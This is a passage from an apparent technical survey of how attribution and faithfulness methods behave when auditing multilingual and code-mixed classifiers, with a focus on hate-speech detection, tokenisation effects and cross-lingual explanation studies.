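Mixing the languages changed the system's action for about 26.5% of the posts. One harmless sentence said there is nothing bad about being a Muslim. The system sent the English version to review but flagged the mixed version, "Muslim aga iruppathil entha problem-um illa". Its only English words are "Muslim" and "problem", and the negation is in Tamil. A classifier fine-tuned on English may well have relied on those two words. This would also explain why the system allowed fewer hateful posts, since a mixed sentence can keep "Asian" and "cunning" while its grammar changes. Nobody has tested this by replacing the English words one at a time.

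In the Tamil results, most posts fell between the thresholds, so the classifier was usually unsure, whereas the Italian curses made it consistently wrong. The choice of network also matters. MetaHateBERT, an existing hate speech classifier, flagged 2.9% of the harmless English posts and 43.6% of their mixed versions. However, a program generated the mixed versions, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of the candidates as faulty, so real mixed posts may give different figures.

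*Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (Chebolu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses existing datasets of Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English common online in India. Detoxify, an English toxicity tool, flagged 98.5% of the abusive posts that contained English profanity but only 6.7% of those that contained Hindi slurs in Latin letters. When it flagged posts with Hindi slurs, it was right 94% of the time, so a developer who looked only at precision would have missed the gap. It also flagged 62.8% of 199 harmless posts that contained slang or quoted abuse.

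A fixed list of words and patterns caught 54.4% of the abusive posts with Hindi slurs, compared with 12.6% for a neural network trained on abuse in Indian languages. The list's lead may partly reflect how the posts were chosen, if the researchers used similar words to select them. They also trained a classifier to weight the three tools differently for each text. This raised the average macro-F1 score from 0.565 to 0.632 when they trained on one Hinglish dataset and tested on the other, but did not improve the score on Hindi written in Latin letters (0.768, compared with 0.770 without the tools).

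### One word, several scores

To find such cues with attribution scores, a developer needs a score for each word, but the network processes tokens. Multilingual networks share one vocabulary among many languages, so they tend to split words into more pieces than single-language networks do. A Spanish BERT keeps "desagradable" ("unpleasant") whole, but mBERT splits it into "desa", "grada" and "ble", so the developer has to combine three scores into one.

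Suppose a classifier labels "un hotel desagradable en Madrid" negative, and an attribution method gives these invented scores:

| Word | Token scores | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hotel | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| desagradable | 0.30, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Madrid | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The sum ranks "desagradable" first, the maximum ranks it second and the average ranks it last. A developer who used the average would suspect that the classifier relies on "Madrid", while one who used the sum would see a sensible explanation.

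The right rule depends on the score. With integrated gradients or SHAP, the scores of a word's pieces can be added, just like the scores of several dialect markers. Adding is a poor choice for gradient norms, because a word can rank high merely by having many pieces. One alternative is to join the pieces' gradients into one vector and take its norm. If the scores in the table were norms, that would give "desagradable" $\sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.05^2} = 0.39$, just below "Madrid". With occlusion, the simplest solution is to remove all the pieces together, which produces a single score for the word.

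Splitting words into tokens also affects deletion-based tests of faithfulness. If a test removes the top tenth of the tokens, it may delete "desa" and leave "grada" and "ble". The classifier might still recognise the word, or it might react to the strange fragment.

### Faithfulness in multilingual networks

Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, compared networks for a single language with mBERT and XLM-R. They used five attribution methods, including attention and integrated gradients, on 15 tasks in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. They divided each faithfulness score by the score for random rankings, so 1 means no better than random. These are the average comprehensiveness scores for four of the languages:

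| Language | BERT, one language | mBERT | RoBERTa, one language | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.525 | 1.604 | 1.588 | 1.210 |
| Chinese | 1.142 | 1.271 | 1.156 | 1.000 |
| French | 1.057 | 1.259 | 1.510 | 1.055 |
| Hindi | 1.177 | 1.157 | 1.097 | 1.084 |

Explanations of XLM-R were less faithful than those of its single-language counterparts in all four languages, but explanations of mBERT were more faithful in three of the four. Covering many languages therefore doesn't by itself make a model's explanations less faithful.

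Zhao and Aletras propose size as one reason. XLM-R has 278 million parameters, at least 2.2 times as many as the single-language RoBERTa networks, while mBERT is closer in size to its counterparts. But most of XLM-R's extra parameters come from its larger vocabulary. Each token has a vector of 768 numbers, so XLM-R's 250,000 tokens take up about 192 million parameters, compared with about 38 million for English RoBERTa's 50,000 tokens. The rest of each network has about 86 million parameters.

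A larger XLM-R with twice as many layers and the same vocabulary gives a cleaner comparison. With it, the average gap in sufficiency grew from 0.100 to 0.186 but the gap in comprehensiveness did not grow, so the evidence that size matters is mixed.

Their other explanation is tokenisation. English RoBERTa splits a word into 1.125 tokens on average and XLM-R into 1.319. Across three languages and both model families, the extra splitting correlated at −0.86 with the difference in sufficiency and −0.91 with the difference in comprehensiveness. These correlations come from six points in two clusters, one for each family, so any other difference between the families could have produced them. The calculation also uses an English sufficiency gap of 0.300, the figure reported for the larger XLM-R, so it mixes the effect of model size with that of splitting.

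Changing the tokeniser gives stronger evidence. Zhao and Aletras gave XLM-R the tokeniser of a French RoBERTa network, built new token vectors to match, and kept the rest of XLM-R's pre-trained parameters. Average comprehensiveness on the French tasks rose from 1.055 to 1.370, closing about 70% of the gap to the French network's 1.510. The change also gave XLM-R a much smaller vocabulary devoted to French, so the difference in how words are split may not account for the whole gain. They tried this only in French.

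The gap may also be partly due to the test. When the researchers weakened each token in proportion to its score instead of deleting a fixed share of tokens, multilingual and single-language networks differed very little. If XLM-R's explanations were much worse overall, this softer test should have shown a gap too.

### Comparisons with random words

Basu and Chakraborty cast more doubt on tokenisation as a general explanation. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven generative language models on English and on sentiment data in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. Their method keeps the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much of the prediction survives:

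$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score for the full text, $s(r)$ is the score with only the chosen tokens kept, and $s(\emptyset)$ is the score for an empty text. If these are 0.78, 0.72 and 0.50, the result is 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79. The test repeats this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. An explanation no better than chance should win about half the time.

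The researchers either deleted the remaining tokens or replaced them with tokens from other texts. This choice can reverse the result, as it did on English inference with Llama 3.2, where attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. The table shows attention's win rates in three languages, with deletion before the slash and replacement after it.

| Model | French | German | Hindi |
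|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.8 / 23.9 | 49.1 / 52.2 | 65.4 / 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8 / 81.8 | 39.1 / 35.1 | 44.6 / 35.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.6 / 62.3 | 82.7 / 70.1 | 50.2 / 51.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 67.2 / 54.4 | 43.2 / 12.0 | 65.4 / – |

Across all the languages, the win rates ranged from 12.0% to 82.7%. Both extremes are for German, with different models and different ways of removing tokens, so the range doesn't measure a difference between languages.

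Tokenisation alone doesn't easily explain GPT-2's Hindi result. Its tokeniser uses 8.1 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English, but only 1.8 times as many for French, yet attention did well in Hindi and very badly in French. The French figure is doubtful because a separate experiment at the same 20% setting gives 49.0% instead of 15.8%. The Hindi figure may also overstate how well attention works. When text is split into tiny pieces, a random fifth of them will seldom include a whole word, so an explanation that picks neighbouring pieces could easily do better. A high win rate also doesn't mean that GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, classifies Hindi sentiment correctly.

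The datasets differed in content as well as language. To control for this, Basu and Chakraborty translated 200 English film-review sentences into French and German, but not Hindi, and repeated the test with GPT-2. The French win rate rose from 15.8% on native data to 37.6%, while the German one fell from 52.4% to 34.1%, so German's lead of nearly 37 points became a small lead for French. They conclude that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, language, dataset and way of removing tokens.

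Tokenisation can still affect how faithful explanations are. In French, a tokeniser suited to the language clearly improved XLM-R's deletion-based scores. But the amount of splitting doesn't predict how faithful explanations will be in another language or model. A developer can't assume that explanations are unfaithful in Hindi because the tokeniser splits it heavily, or faithful in French because it doesn't.

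### Matching word scores across translations

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, proposed a test that avoids deletion altogether. If a network treats a sentence and its translation alike, they argue, a faithful method should give matching words similar scores. They fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R on English inference data and calculated word scores for English test pairs and their translations. An alignment program matched the words, and the researchers added up the scores of all the foreign words that correspond to one English word *k*:

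$$\bar{\omega}_k = \sum_{j:\,(k, j) \in A} \omega_j$$

*A* is the set of matched words. For instance, "8pm" matches the two German words "20 Uhr". If these score 0.2 and 0.3, "8pm" gets a matched score of 0.5 from the German sentence. The test result is the rank correlation between the English scores and the matched scores, averaged over sentences and over Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French.

Gradient times input scored 0.72 when the researchers combined the components of each token's score with the L2 norm, but only 0.06 with the mean. Occlusion scored 0.15 and LIME 0.04. Averaged over all methods, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.41 for the four main languages, 0.27 for Swahili, 0.25 for Urdu and 0.14 for Thai. The networks were also less accurate in Swahili, Urdu and Thai, so the agreement may be low because they processed the translations differently, not because the explanations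 were wrong.

One result suggests that the test measures something other than faithfulness. A method that uses only the strength of a layer's activations, and not the label the network predicts, scored 0.70, nearly the best result. Words with the same meaning can have similarly strong activations in two languages whether or not they affect the prediction.

Explanations in two languages can also agree because the classifier uses the same shortcut in both. If a filter treats the word for "Muslim" as a sign of hatred in both English and Spanish, faithful explanations will highlight it in both and score high on the test. A faithful method can also fail the test. Nozza's zero-shot classifier reacted to the literal words of an Italian curse that has no direct English equivalent, so faithful explanations of a tweet containing the curse and of its English translation should differ.

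Rajaee and Monz (2024), in *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models*, found signs that shortcuts carry over from one language to another. They fine-tuned mBERT on English inference data, in which high word overlap suggests entailment, and tested it on pairs whose sentences were in different languages and so shared few words. Average accuracy on true entailments fell from 61.3% to 22.3%, while accuracy on the other pairs rose from 67.3% to 70.5%. We would expect this if mBERT had carried the overlap shortcut into other languages, but it may also have treated the difference in language itself as a sign that the sentences don't match.

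In another experiment, shuffling the words of every training sentence lowered average accuracy on normal test sentences in 15 languages only from 65.7% to 63.8%. Good results in many languages therefore don't show that the network has learned sentence structure in any of them.

Translation can also change the cue under study. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) showed that translating a premise and a hypothesis separately can reduce their word overlap, because the translator may translate the same English word differently in each. A test for the overlap shortcut would then give a different result even if the classifier had not changed.

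### What an English audit can establish

Some audits also ask a model to explain, in English, its label for a text in another language. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) had two language models label translated HateXplain posts, quote the words that served as evidence and give a reason. They varied only the language of the reason. Masking the words that Qwen2.5-7B quoted changed its label for 71.4% of the Chinese posts when it gave its reason in Chinese, and for 52.0% when it gave its reason in English. For Hindi posts, switching the reason from Hindi to English lowered the figure from 61.6% to 56.7%. The accuracy of the labels barely changed.

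For one Chinese post, Llama 3.1 quoted a slur in its Chinese explanation but not in its English one, so an auditor who read only the English would have missed that key word. The researchers did not compare the quoted words with random words. The models may have quoted fewer words when writing in English, which would also reduce the effect of masking them.

An audit of English texts can show that a classifier relies on a cue in English. If it relies on "Muslim", that is a good reason to test the corresponding words in other languages and posts that mix those languages with English. But the English audit can't rule out other cues in other languages. For example, no set of English sentences would have contained "porca puttana", and translating the set into Italian might not have produced it either.

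A few posts originally written in Italian would have been more informative. The curses appeared in 29% of Nozza's Italian test tweets, so a random sample of ten would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one. They would be rarer in ordinary traffic, because keyword searches had made them unusually common in that dataset. An Italian speaker could replace the curse in a sampled post with a milder one that expresses the same annoyance and check whether the classifier still labels the post as hatred of women.
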